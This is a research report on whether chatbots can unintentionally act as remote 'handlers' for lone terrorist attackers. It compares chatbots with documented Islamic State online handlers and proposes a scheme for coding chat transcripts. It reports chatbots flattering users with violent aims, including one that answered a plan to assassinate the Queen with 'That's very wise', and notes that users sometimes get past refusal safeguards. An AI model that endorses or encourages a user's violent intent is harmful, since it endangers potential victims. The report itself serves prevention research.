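# Chatbots as Unintended Remote Handlers of Lone Attackers

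## Lone attackers, online handlers and chatbots

A lone attacker is a person who carries out an attack alone, whether or not others encouraged or advised them. A handler is a person who guides an attacker from a distance. Between about 2014 and 2017, members of Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held territory in Syria and Iraq, guided some lone attackers in other countries through messaging apps. Researchers have called these handlers virtual planners, virtual entrepreneurs and cybercoaches. Several lone attackers since 2021 talked beforehand with a chatbot, a program that holds a written conversation. Can a chatbot that nobody has directed to promote violence do for a lone attacker what a human handler did?

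In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, published in July 2025, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, Jonathan Hall (2025), knew of only one case anywhere in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack. In that case, a man took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. By December 2025, the extremism researcher Kye Allen (2025) had listed five more plots and attacks from that year alone in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, does not think that chatbots have replaced people. But he told the broadcaster DW, in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), that some lone attackers now turn to ChatGPT for the support that virtual planners used to offer.

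### How alone lone attackers are

Lone attackers have carried out most terrorist attacks in Europe since the late 2010s, according to *The New Grey Zone* (Neumann, 2026). They tend to use simple means and, on average, kill fewer people than groups do. *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026) reports 52 lone attacks across the West in 2024, up from 32 the year before.

Counts like these depend on who qualifies as a lone attacker, and researchers have never agreed on that. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Pantucci, Ellis and Chaplais, 2015) reviewed more than fifty publications and found no consistent definition. The Danish security service excluded anyone who had ever had contact with a terrorist group. Others accepted past membership, and some even counted pairs and trios. Most agreed that nobody should be directing the attacker, which excludes a man who attacks by himself but takes instructions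 from a handler over an app. Some of the literature classifies him separately, as a "solo terrorist". The broader definition above includes him because he is the kind of attacker a chatbot user needs to be compared with.

"Alone" also poorly describes the months before an attack. *End of the Lone Wolf* (Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues, 2017) concludes that most lone attackers were alone largely in the act itself. The researchers studied 125 cases from Western Europe and North America between 1978 and 2015, which they believe is nearly all of them. In 78 percent of cases, the attacker had encountered encouragement or justification for violence from an outside source. In just under a third, other people gave concrete help with the preparations. And 58 percent of the attackers had given others some sign of violent intent before the attack, often months or years ahead, which is usually called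 leakage.

The study counts concrete help generously. One of its examples is Timothy McVeigh, whose associate Terry Nichols helped him prepare the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which many people would call a two-person plot. The study also defines "encouragement" broadly, to include exposure to extremist ideas and authority figures as well as personal urging. Still, a stricter count would have to lower the numbers a lot to change the general conclusion that lone attackers have usually drawn on other people for their motive and sometimes for their means.

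Many lone attackers had wanted more company than they got. Pantucci and colleagues report that lone attackers often have trouble getting on with others, that some tried to join groups and failed, and that several authors describe the internet as a surrogate community for them. A chatbot has an obvious appeal to someone in that position because, as Hall points out, it is always available. It is also patient, and the user doesn't have to share it with anyone.

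### From sermons to conversations

Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born cleric who joined al-Qaeda in Yemen, preceded Islamic State's handlers. The journalist Scott Shane, speaking at Brookings (2015), described him as by far the most influential English-language recruiter al-Qaeda ever had. In sermons on YouTube, Awlaki called on listeners to attack by themselves. *ISIL’s Virtual Planners* (Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, 2017) cites an estimate that his videos and writings influenced around 90 known extremists in the United States and Europe. An American drone strike killed him in 2011, with little effect on his audience. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Enduring Influence of Anwar al-Awlaki* reports that a YouTube search for his name returned 40,000 results in 2013 and more than 65,000 by June 2016.

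But a sermon is the same for everyone who hears it, so a listener who wondered whether his plan made sense, or who lost his nerve the night before, got no reply. Awlaki could issue the call, as Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman put it, and then only hope that somebody would answer. He did work more directly with a few people, and helped plan the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, but that was the older kind of plot, which al-Qaeda directed centrally.

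Islamic State's handlers, who belonged to the group's external operations division, could reply to supporters. Most of these supporters had never met them, but the handlers helped choose the target and the timing, and stayed in touch while the attacker prepared. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman think social media and end-to-end encryption made this possible. Social media let supporters and handlers find each other, and end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender's and the recipient's devices can read it, hid what they said. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman argue that without encryption, the authorities would have broken up essentially every such plot.

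Constant contact also let a handler work on a person's doubts, and the person could come to feel close to someone on the other side of the world. Handlers could not train anyone face to face, which Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman count as a real disadvantage of the method. This limit also makes a comparison with chatbots reasonable, because the attacker experienced the handler mostly as words on a phone.

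### What a chatbot does with a conversation

ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from a huge quantity of text and use them to write a reply by predicting one word at a time. Each prediction draws on the conversation so far, so a grievance the user typed an hour ago, or a role the user asked the chatbot to play, can still affect the reply. The process is also partly random, and the same message may get different answers on different days.

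A new conversation normally starts with no record of earlier ones, but some products have a memory feature that stores details from past sessions and uses them in later ones. Allen (2025), in *You Talkin’ to Me?*, contrasts this with an older kind of influence. John Hinckley Jr., who shot President Reagan in 1981, was obsessed with the film *Taxi Driver*, which countless other people watched without shooting anyone. The film was the same for every viewer, whereas a chatbot adapts its replies to the user, over weeks or months if the product has a memory.

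How it changes depends partly on training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers have people compare or rate its replies, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people preferred. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People tend to like hearing that they are right, so a model trained on their approval can develop a tendency to agree with users and flatter them, which is called sycophancy.

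Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, calls such models "structurally biased toward agreement" and cites research presented in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. By Varga's own account, however, that research found that this kind of training *can* produce sycophancy, which is a weaker claim and doesn't establish how sycophantic any given model is. Varga has also developed a product that monitors people's conversations with AI, so he has some interest in the problem being large. Hall, who has no such product, agrees that chatbots are "eager to please" but argues that their output depends overwhelmingly on what the user asks, observing that even a chatbot playing Osama bin Laden will supply a recipe for lemon sponge if asked for one.

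The same eagerness can be dangerous when the user brings up violence. The Windsor attacker told his chatbot that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and its reply began "That's very wise".

Developers also train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons, but users sometimes get past these safeguards. The safeguards are probably also better suited to blocking weapon instructions, which are fairly easy to recognise, than sympathetic replies to an angry person, which usually look like ordinary kindness. The reply in the Windsor case contained no instructions.

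Well-known chatbots run on the servers of a provider, a company that can see or store conversations and scan them automatically, which matters a good deal for prevention. OpenAI's systems, for example, flagged the account of the future Tumbler Ridge attacker months before the shooting. The owner of an end-to-end encrypted app could not have read a handler's messages this way. When people run a model on their own computer, no provider is involved, and Hall expects that kind of use to be harder to detect.

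### What "unintended" means

This report is about chatbots that no provider, character designer or extremist group set up to promote violence. The word "unintended" refers to the intentions of the people behind the chatbot and leaves the user's intentions open. The chatbot's part in the outcome is still unintended even if the user knows exactly what he wants and spends weeks trying to get it.

A chatbot's role as a handler can be unintended and still foreseeable. A provider may know that its model flatters people, or that some users ask it about attacks, and release it anyway. Whether that makes the provider responsible is a separate question for courts and legislators.

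"Unintended" can mean two different things here. The first is that people use a product in ways its makers did not plan. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), recall that in the 1970s the Provisional IRA used in its attacks a timer that a Swiss firm sold to remind motorists about their parking, presumably without the firm's knowledge. Terrorists have always looked for such uses in ordinary products, and a person who asks a chatbot for facts about a target is doing much the same. The second meaning applies only to products that can converse. Over a long series of conversations, a chatbot's replies might help to form a person's intention as well as serve it, a difference Varga describes as that between an instrument and an environment. Hall also allows for this possibility, and declines to treat AI purely as a tool because some terrorist outcomes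 "will be unforeseen and unintended".

Chatbots that extremists build for recruitment pose a more familiar problem than unintended handlers, which have no recruiter behind them for the police to find. In a report that Dawn carried, an investigator at the research firm Graphika described chatbots that imitated dead or imprisoned Islamic State militants, though their answers were generic and it was unclear who had made them. RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit* warns of AI agents that could seek out vulnerable people and start the conversation themselves. As of December 2025, Allen judged the terrorist chatbot "more a spectre than a reality". Even if it becomes common, the police will still have recruiters to look for.

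The distinction is not always clear. On Character.ai, a site where users create chatbot characters for others to talk to, Hall found one whose maker had described it as a senior Islamic State commander. It glorified the group enthusiastically, though the maker seems to have meant it as satire or provocation. In such cases, outsiders may be unable to establish the maker's purpose.

### The four functions

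Chatbots can be compared with human handlers on four functions. Target selection is choosing whom or what to attack, and where and when. Logistics is practical help with weapons, money, contacts, preparation or avoiding discovery. Reassurance is responding to doubt or fear in a way that makes the person more ready to act. Escalation is moving the person a step further from grievance towards an attack. When applied to a chatbot, these terms describe what its replies did in the conversation and do not imply intent, whereas a human handler wanted the attack to happen.

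Separating the functions also helps with the main objection. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin see little evidence that generative AI gives terrorists a new capability. They argue that people could already research a target from a laptop, and that the chatbot mostly saves time. This is a good argument about target selection and much of logistics. Adam Hadley, director of the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism, accepts a version of it in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, saying that a determined person will find most information eventually. He worries more that chatbots converse, so that a person who once had only a manual might now have "a bomb-making coach".

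Sceptics about persuasion say that people are stubborn and inattentive, and that they filter what they read through their existing beliefs. They are also right that nobody has yet shown how a process as messy as radicalisation could be automated. But the research on stubbornness deals mainly with media messages and their audiences, and someone who already leans towards violence and returns to the same chatbot every night is an unusual audience. Such a person may have no reason to resist a sycophantic reply, because it agrees with what they already believe. Only evidence from real conversations and experiments can settle whether such replies make anyone more ready to attack.

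The comparison has to begin with what human handlers did under each of the four headings and how much difference it made. The same headings can then be used to code chatbot transcripts message by message. Coding records what a reply contained, but deciding how much the chatbot contributed to what the user went on to do takes a further judgement. The remaining problems are practical ones for the provider, such as how to detect users who are moving towards an attack and how to intervene, whether by changing the chatbot's replies, closing the account or reporting the user to the police or another authority (a referral).

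## What online handlers did and how much it helped

A terrorist cell gives its members a plan, equipment, company and some pressure not to back out. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman argue that Islamic State's handlers could provide all of this by message, an approach they call the virtual planner model. In their view, this model allowed the kind of internet extremist who would probably have botched his attack ten years earlier to become a serious threat.

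One case chosen to show what a handler could do is that of Junead Khan, a British delivery driver who first meant to travel to Syria. In early 2015 he began considering an attack at home instead, and used his job to scout American military bases in Britain. That July he exchanged messages with Junaid Hussain, a British member of Islamic State, who discussed several possible plans with him and sent him a bomb-making manual. Police arrested Khan before he could attack. Hussain clearly helped, but Khan seems to have settled on the type of target, a good part of the plot, before those messages.

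HSToday, a news site on homeland security, describes "virtually planned" plots as those in which the attacker had sustained online contact with Islamic State operatives but no physical connection to the group, such as having trained or fought with it. It traces the category to a 2015 typology by Thomas Hegghammer and Petter Nesser, who called it "remote communication with directives". The category excludes some plotters with contacts in Syria, because a man who has been through a training camp may owe his abilities to the camp rather than to his online handler.

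### How Islamic State organised its handlers

According to Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, Islamic State assigned each handler a region that suited his nationality and languages. The Australian Neil Prakash handled Australians, including the leaders of a cell that was preparing to attack on Anzac Day, the national day of remembrance, when police broke it up in April 2015. Prakash and the plotters all had links to the same Islamic centre in Melbourne, so this was partly an existing local network that had moved online. The Indonesian Bahrun Naim worked with a cell on the island of Batam that wanted to fire a rocket at Singapore, and he planned to send technicians to help.

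Some handlers dealt with many people at once. Indian intelligence officials believed that Yusuf al-Hindi, who covered South Asia, was in touch with more than 800 Indians through Facebook and WhatsApp, too many for him to have coached more than a few closely.

The best-known English-speaking handlers were a group of about a dozen in Raqqa, Syria, whom the FBI called the Legion. Hussain, their most prominent member, was a former hacker who had left Britain in 2013 while on bail. Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, who also appears in several American cases, worked closely with the group but didn't belong to it. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman describe handlers as part of a formal command structure, but it is unclear whether men like Hussain and al-Sudani took orders from superiors on particular plots or mostly ran their own.

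Most of the public evidence on the American cases comes from court filings, which often reproduce a handler's messages and so are unusually good evidence of what he wrote. They are less reliable on how much he mattered, because prosecutors wrote most of them and had reason to make a plot look serious.

### A target and a plan

Munir Abdulkader, a 21-year-old from Ohio, opened Twitter accounts in July 2014 to support Islamic State, and by the following spring he was taking direction from Hussain. He wanted to go to Syria. The prosecutor, Timothy Mangan, told the court that Hussain helped turn him towards an attack at home after the two decided that going to an airport had become too dangerous.

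Hussain then told Abdulkader to kidnap a particular soldier, whose name and address Hussain supplied, film himself killing the soldier, and then attack a police station in Cincinnati. This is the most complete form of target selection, because the handler chose the victim, added a second target and set their order. The men also discussed weapons, which counts as logistics. When Abdulkader wrote excitedly about his first visit to a shooting range, Hussain replied that next time he would be shooting unbelievers. This was escalation rather than reassurance, because Abdulkader had expressed no doubt or fear.

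Hussain had less success with Usaamah Rahim, who was plotting with two other men in New England. In 2015 he instructed Rahim to murder an organiser of a contest for cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad. Rahim passed the instructions to an accomplice and bought knives, then announced that he couldn't wait and would attack police officers instead. Like other online handlers, Hussain had no means of holding him to the chosen target. When officers approached Rahim in a car park, he moved towards them with a knife and they shot him dead.

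### Money and an introduction

Al-Sudani gave Mohamed Jalloh more practical help. Jalloh, a former National Guard member from Virginia, travelled to West Africa in 2015 and met a man who could help him join Islamic State in Libya, but he decided not to go. On the way home he contacted al-Sudani online, and they wrote to each other regularly through the first half of 2016.

During those months, al-Sudani twice arranged for Jalloh to receive money, $700 in all. He also introduced Jalloh to a contact in the United States, hoping the two would plan an attack together. Jalloh met the contact, who was an FBI informant, and they discussed possible attacks. Jalloh then went to buy a gun, and the FBI arrested him in July 2016. A court later sentenced him to 11 years in prison.

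Both kinds of help were real logistical support, but neither did the plot much good. Many people could save or borrow seven hundred dollars. The introduction harmed the plot, though al-Sudani had no way of knowing that from so far away.

### A date and a test of loyalty

Emanuel Lutchman, a 25-year-old from Rochester, New York, found al-Sudani's contact details in an Islamic State document in December 2015. Like Abdulkader and Jalloh, he wanted to go abroad and fight. Al-Sudani told Lutchman he would first have to prove himself with an attack in the United States, and promised to vouch for him once he reached Libya. This is one of the clearest examples of escalation in the American cases.

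Al-Sudani also picked the date, New Year's Eve, when there would be crowds. He advised Lutchman on avoiding capture and kept encouraging him as the day approached. But Lutchman chose the place himself, a local restaurant whose owner had repeatedly chased him away for begging. On 30 December Lutchman recorded the pledge of allegiance that al-Sudani had asked for, and the FBI arrested him straight afterwards.

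Lutchman believed he had three accomplices, but all three worked for the FBI, which also paid the $40 for supplies that he couldn't afford. He was mentally ill, had apparently stopped taking his medication, and had tried several times to kill himself. Al-Sudani probably couldn't have judged any of this from messages.

### A recruit who lost her nerve

Rachid Kassim, a Frenchman who handled plots in France, had a recruit who backed out, at least from the first plan. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman describe how he wrote on Telegram to Sarah Hervouët, a 23-year-old convert preparing an attack in Cogolin, in south-eastern France. On his instructions, she drafted a will, wrote farewell letters to her relatives and recorded a pledge. Each task made it a little harder to turn back. But Kassim wanted the police to kill her, and she no longer wanted to go through with it.

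Kassim put her in touch with two women who were preparing an attack in Paris. None of the women had known one another before he connected them. The group tried to set off a car bomb near Notre-Dame but failed. Police arrested them in September 2016, and one of the women stabbed an officer during the arrests.

Kassim dealt with Hervouët's reluctance by changing her task, rather than talking her out of her doubts as handlers are usually pictured doing. This kept her moving towards violence. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman take the episode as proof of how quickly a handler could adapt. That is fair, but Kassim lost the attack he had originally planned, and the one he moved her to also failed.

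### Permission, publicity and recruitment

Handlers did several things that don't fit neatly under target selection, logistics, reassurance or escalation.

Handlers sometimes gave religious permission. In 2015 Munther Saleh, a young man in New York, asked Hussain on behalf of a friend whether it was permissible to attack police and deliberately die doing so. Hussain said it was, if the friend had no other way to fight them, and asked for a video. Hussain was a former hacker, not a cleric, and his authority came from being in Raqqa with Islamic State.

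Religious encouragement could also be much vaguer. Elton Simpson was one of two men who opened fire outside the cartoon contest in Garland, Texas, in May 2015. In the months before, he had asked Mohamed Abdullahi Hassan, an American in Somalia who supported Islamic State and called himself Miski, to interpret a dream. Miski replied that the virgins of paradise were waiting eagerly. He later suggested that Simpson might miss the chance to emigrate because God was keeping him for something better. These exchanges contained no instructions and no mention of an attack, but they probably meant a good deal to Simpson.

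Handlers also wanted publicity. Hussain and al-Sudani both asked recruits to record a pledge or a last message before attacking, so that Islamic State could claim the attack. Their orders to different recruits were so similar that the two men may have shared a script. The recordings helped the group more than the attacker, although making one may also have strengthened the attacker's commitment. Hervouët's farewell letters were perhaps meant to do the same.

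Finally, handlers recruited people and connected them. Hussain gave an American supporter, Jalil Aziz, a Turkish phone number to pass on to someone who wanted to join Islamic State, and named another member of the Legion as a fallback. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman think constant contact may have brought in more recruits than sermons did, because it can recreate some of the social pressure of a cell. But people could refuse, as Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton of Minnesota did in 2014 when Hussain and a colleague, Reyaad Khan, asked him to carry out an attack. He later went to prison for lying about the contact.

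### Whether the functions came in order

In the documented cases, handlers did not work through their functions in sequence, from feeding a grievance to choosing a target, arranging the means and calming last-minute nerves. Hussain encouraged Abdulkader, planned with him and then encouraged him again. Lutchman received his test of loyalty and his date early on, and moral support throughout. Hervouët had already written her will when her reluctance led Kassim to return to choosing a target.

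The starting point is more consistent across cases. Abdulkader, Jalloh, Lutchman and Junead Khan had all hoped to join Islamic State abroad before they planned anything at home. As governments tightened their borders and travel became harder, several handlers steered people who had hoped to emigrate toward attacks at home instead. These four men had accepted the group's cause before a handler wrote to them. In such cases, the handler's main contribution was often to change where and when they would fight.

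Any of the functions may appear in any message, so they are better not treated as stages of a process. A person can also get a lot of one function and none of another.

### What American plotters gained

*Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning* (Dass, 2024) reports that eight of the 38 Islamic State-inspired plots against the United States between March 2014 and March 2017, about one in five, involved online contact with handlers. Handlers also figured in at least six other American terrorism cases, some of which concerned travel to Syria, for a total of 14 cases and 19 people. These numbers come from court filings and interviews with officials, lawyers and reporters, and they may be too low because investigators can't always read encrypted messages.

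The cases divide roughly into direct plotting, where a handler helped to design an attack, and encouragement and facilitation, where he urged people on, advised them or made introductions. Abdulkader's case is direct plotting. Lutchman's is harder to classify, because al-Sudani chose the date and set the test but left Lutchman to find the place.

The handlers' results were poor. In one of the eight cases, Aziz mostly ran supporters' Twitter accounts and passed on contact details. In the other seven, the plotters killed nobody, although one of them, Justin Sullivan of North Carolina, had murdered a neighbour in December 2014 for reasons that nobody has fully established. At Garland, Simpson and his partner had six guns and body armour, but they wounded only one security officer, in the ankle, before a traffic policeman with a pistol stopped them within about fifteen seconds.

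A sceptic can easily explain this record. Handlers had almost no control over their recruits, who were often naive, talkative or unwell, and couldn't meet them to find this out. They gave advice about places they didn't know. Much of the advice was poor, or so obvious that it hardly counts as help, such as suggesting a knife to someone who already wanted to stab people. When Sullivan told Hussain that he would carry out an attack very soon, Hussain answered, "Can u make a video first?" Sullivan said no. That request may have been nearly all the practical direction Hussain ever gave him, though he also offered encouragement and comradeship.

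Contact with handlers also exposed plots. Encryption could hide their conversations, but plotters and handlers usually had to find each other in the open, where the FBI was also looking. In five of the seven cases, the FBI had an informant or undercover agent in contact with a plotter, and Hussain and al-Sudani mistook some of them for allies. Unlike the remote handlers, the informants and agents could also meet plotters in person.

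On this view, handlers added very little except encouragement, which propaganda already provided in bulk. It is hard to find a better account of the American plots, but the FBI's success makes the handlers look less effective than they may have been. Abdulkader had a named victim, an address and a rifle he had just bought, and nobody can say what he would have done if his accomplice had been genuine. On the other hand, informants sometimes supplied company or equipment that the plotter lacked, so some of these plots might not have progressed without them.

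Garland shows how difficult it can be to separate the influences on an attacker. On the day of the attack, one of the gunmen exchanged 109 encrypted messages with a terrorist overseas, reportedly Hussain, and the FBI still couldn't read them by December 2015. An undercover FBI agent had also been in touch with Simpson and urged him to "tear up Texas" a few days before the attack.

### Europe and Rachid Kassim

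Handlers were involved in more plots in Europe, and some of those plots killed people. *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* (Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal, 2016) examined 38 plots and attacks linked to Islamic State between January 2014 and October 2016. In half of them, members of the group's networks gave instructions online.

Dass puts the number at "at least 16". The counts probably differ because three of the 19 cases involved former foreign fighters, and such cases fall outside HSToday's description of a virtually planned plot. The study's own list also marks several of the remaining cases with words such as "likely" or "possible". Half is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often online instruction appeared in European plots, but a generous one for how often a handler directed an attacker whom the group had never trained.

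Kassim has the strongest record of any handler in Europe. French authorities foiled 17 plots in 2016, and investigators thought he was behind more than half. He also had links to two lethal attacks that at first seemed undirected. In June 2016, a man killed a police officer and the officer's wife at their home in Magnanville, near Paris. The next month, two teenagers murdered an 85-year-old priest in Normandy.

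How far Kassim directed the Magnanville killer is disputed, and the priest had two killers, not one. Still, three people died in attacks of the kind that handlers were trying to bring about, so the American record of seven plots without a victim doesn't fully show how much handlers helped attackers.

Noble and Sigler (2017), in *The Human Drones of ISIS*, reproduce a chat between an Islamic State controller and the man who attacked people on a train at Würzburg, Germany, in July 2016. They compare such attackers to drones, and note that German and French officials also spoke of attacks by remote control. The comparison helps explain why a group might like to strike from a distance with few resources, but it exaggerates the handler's power over the attacker. Rahim changed his target because he was tired of waiting, and Hervouët lost his desire to carry out the mission. The Würzburg attacker's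 controller wanted him to run people over, but he had no driving licence and took an axe instead.

Online handlers did not direct most of the deadliest attacks of those years. Three attacks caused the great majority of deaths from 2014 to 2016, and trained cells that Islamic State had sent to Europe carried out two of them. A year after the third, in Nice, no evidence of contact with terrorists overseas had emerged. *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2018) finds that virtually planned attacks in Europe and the United States were less successful than those by foreign fighters.

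The role of online handlers is less clear in the December 2016 attack on a Christmas market in Berlin, in which Anis Amri killed 12 people. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman open their article with this attack because Amri had communicated with Islamic State operatives over Telegram at least once. But he also had extremist mentors and friends in Germany, and it is unclear how much of the planning, if any, came from abroad. It is much easier to establish that an attacker had contact with a handler than to establish how much difference the contact made.

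Dass counted 57 virtually directed Islamic State plots worldwide between 2014 and 2020 and found that 89 percent failed. About six succeeded, most of them with knives or vehicles. Nesser and colleagues write that more terrorists in Europe were receiving instructions online than before, but that apart from the scale of the Islamic State threat, less was new than most people assumed.

Roughly 11 percent of Dass's plots succeeded and 89 percent failed. *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reports that counting only launched attacks would miss 58.2 percent of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe, so about 42 percent of all recorded plots there got as far as an attack. The gap between the two datasets is only suggestive, because they cover different places and years and a launched attack can still fail, but it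 doesn't show that handlers improved a plotter's chances.

The evidence also doesn't show that online handlers made plots less likely to succeed. People who turn to a stranger in Syria for help may have the least ability and the fewest friends, and they might have failed even more often alone. The count of handled plots may also leave out attackers whose encrypted messages investigators never read, some of whom presumably succeeded.

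### Handlers since 2017

The number of plots directed online fell sharply after 2016. Dass points to the deaths of key handlers between 2015 and 2017, and to the loss of territory that had given Islamic State much of its glamour. But remote guidance continued. Two handlers, one of them the Tajik Tojiddin Nazarov, used messaging apps to guide Rakhmat Akilov, who drove a truck into people in Stockholm in April 2017.

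That same year, a handler in Syria worked with brothers in Sydney who wanted to bring down an airliner. Islamic State sent them parts and instructions, which may be the most impressive logistics of any remotely guided plot. According to Australian police, the brothers built a working bomb. They never got it onto the plane, possibly because the luggage was too heavy, and police believed that airport security would have caught it anyway. Another of their brothers, an Islamic State commander, had connected them with the handler, so they had not met by chance online.

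Much of the later activity involves Islamic State Khorasan, the group's branch in Afghanistan. In December 2023 the authorities in Kyrgyzstan uncovered a plot by two 16-year-olds to attack a city square and a church. The teenagers' phones contained instructions for making explosives and correspondence with recruiters. Dass also describes an alleged explosives expert in Iraq who advised at least one of two 16-year-olds in Germany on bomb-making and targets. He writes that a looser network of sympathisers has replaced well-known figures like Hussain and Kassim, and that much of what these sympathisers do falls short of formal planning.

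The deadliest attack Dass discusses took place at Crocus City Hall in Moscow in March 2024, when four men killed more than 130 people. One of them said in an interrogation video that an online preacher had contacted him on Telegram and offered him money. If this is true, messaging played a part in an attack far larger than any that Hussain or Kassim guided. But the attackers also reportedly had links to a wider network in Dagestan, where Russian security services found explosives and other weapons. Dass doubts that remote guidance often leads to large attacks without this kind of help on the ground, which a lone person with a phone would not have.

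Many plotters now have no contact with a recruiter, especially the young. European authorities foiled 73 jihadist plots between January 2022 and March 2025. About 37 percent of the plots by adults involved some contact with an online recruiter, compared with 13 percent of those that involved minors. Teenagers make and share much of the propaganda that other teenagers see. The minors also seem to have been careless. Where the source of the lead is known, most of their plots were discovered through their own online posts.

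### What a chatbot should be compared with

Whether a chatbot seems to act like a handler could depend on which handler it is compared with. Almost any chatbot would look harmless next to Hussain in the Abdulkader case, where he supplied a victim's address and a two-part plan. But in the Sullivan case he mainly cheered Sullivan on and asked for a video, and by that standard almost any encouraging reply from a chatbot would look like the work of a handler.

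The ordinary handled plot is a fairer baseline. In such a plot, a handler performs some of the four functions, unevenly and in no particular order, for a person already drawn to violence. The handler has a poor idea of who that person is, and the plot usually fails. A chatbot that only gave someone steady reassurance would be doing part of what handlers did, arguably the part they did most. The comparison doesn't require the chatbot to have produced a competent attacker, because handlers seldom did.

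Handlers offered some things that an ordinary chatbot cannot closely match. Al-Sudani could send money and promise a welcome in Libya. Kassim knew other plotters and could place a wavering recruit with them. When Hussain told a questioner that an attack was permissible, he spoke as a member of the organisation the questioner wanted to fight for. A chatbot can produce the same sentence, but the user may not take it as seriously.

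The nine-in-ten failure rate for plots with handlers may not apply to attackers who get help from a chatbot. Handled plots often failed because contact with a handler drew police attention or because the handler trusted an informant. Someone who talks only to a chatbot runs neither risk, although the provider may be able to read the whole conversation.

A comparison of handlers and chatbots also has to count cases the same way for both. The figures for handlers include foiled plots, and the court records even include Ali-Skelton's refusal. A list of chatbot users who went on to attack leaves out everyone who had similar conversations and did nothing, so comparing it with an ordinary list of handlers' contacts would make chatbots look more dangerous. Al-Hindi had more than 800 contacts in India alone, and very few of them can have attacked anyone.

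## How to code a chat transcript for the handler's functions

Coding a transcript means sorting its passages into categories by written rules, so that a second person who applies the same rules gets much the same result. The procedure below codes for the handler's four functions and borrows several checks from researchers who have coded other kinds of chatbot conversation. The coder first grades the record, because a leaked excerpt can't support the same conclusions as a complete log. The coder then divides the conversation into episodes and records, for each one, which function the chatbot's reply served, who raised the subject, how specific the reply was, and whether the chatbot refused, informed, encouraged or directed.

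### Grading the record

The best record is a full log, with dates and both sides of every conversation. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found in logs donated by users that ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree. A new branch appears when the user asks for a different reply, or edits an earlier message and sends it again. The researchers kept one branch of each conversation, which suited their purpose. Someone looking for a handler should read the other branches too, because a user who asked for five versions of a reply until the chatbot approved of his plan had a large part in producing that approval.

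A court exhibit ranks second. The messages are usually genuine, but a lawyer may have chosen which ones to include. WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026), for example, draws on ChatGPT transcripts from court documents. A plaintiff's complaint ranks lower because it mixes quotations with the plaintiff's account of what they meant, often before the defendant has answered. A press report based on an undisclosed source ranks last. It may be accurate, but readers can't tell what the source left out.

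A record's grade can also rise as better evidence is released. In September 2026 a magazine described the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, but the article "does not describe its sources", according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that in December a judge ordered the release of the logs but held back the passages on weapons and explosives. A coder who has only the released part can't properly assess logistics. Since one case can contain several grades, it makes sense to grade each passage separately.

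The grade limits what the coder may claim. Only a full log supports counts and proportions. An exhibit can show that a chatbot wrote a given passage, but not how typical that passage was. Claims from complaints and anonymous sources belong in a separate column, marked as allegations, and not in the totals.

### Dividing the conversation into episodes

An episode is a series of consecutive messages about one topic that might relate to violence, such as a grudge against a particular person or a question about a weapon. It begins when the user or the chatbot raises the topic, and ends when they drop it or the session closes. If the user returns to the topic the next day, a new episode begins. Ten consecutive messages about the same date count as one episode, so a chatbot doesn't appear more dangerous just because it spreads the same content over more messages.

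Episodes are a better unit to code than single messages, although messages are easier to count and easier for software to label. A reply such as "yes, that would be better" means nothing without the question, and a conversation can move towards violence too slowly for any one message to show it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that, in simulated conversations about mental health, worrying chatbot behaviour sometimes built up turn by turn, and in other conversations appeared early and persisted, or rose and then declined. A coder should number the episodes in order so that these changes stay visible.

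Two coders can't compare their answers if they divide the log differently. The simplest solution is for one person to mark the boundaries and both coders to use them.

### Defining the functions

An episode can receive more than one mark, or none.

| Function | Mark it when the chatbot | Leave it unmarked when the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | suggests, compares or narrows down whom or what to attack, or where or when | describes a public place to someone who has not linked it to violence |
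| Logistics | gives practical help with weapons, money, contacts, preparation or avoiding discovery | explains a gun law to someone with no violent purpose |
| Reassurance | answers a doubt or fear about attacking with a reason to go ahead | comforts an upset person without supporting violence |
| Escalation | turns a grievance towards violence, approves of a violent aim or sets a task that commits the user to it | agrees that somebody treated the user badly |

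Reassurance and escalation are the easiest functions to confuse because both can consist of warm words. The chatbot's reply to the Windsor attacker was escalation, since he had expressed no doubt for it to answer. The coder can't see whether a reply made anyone readier to act, so they have to code it by what it supported.

The same answer about target selection or logistics can be harmless or harmful depending on what the user wants, so the coder should look for a violent purpose that the user had already revealed in the conversation or in anything the chatbot's memory carried over. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from real conversations, likewise counts a harmful reply only if the user's intent appears earlier. But some attackers never state their purpose, and applying this rule strictly would leave their records almost blank. The coder can put those episodes under a separate heading,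 "purpose unstated", with their own total.

Most of the remaining disagreements will probably come from a few kinds of near miss.

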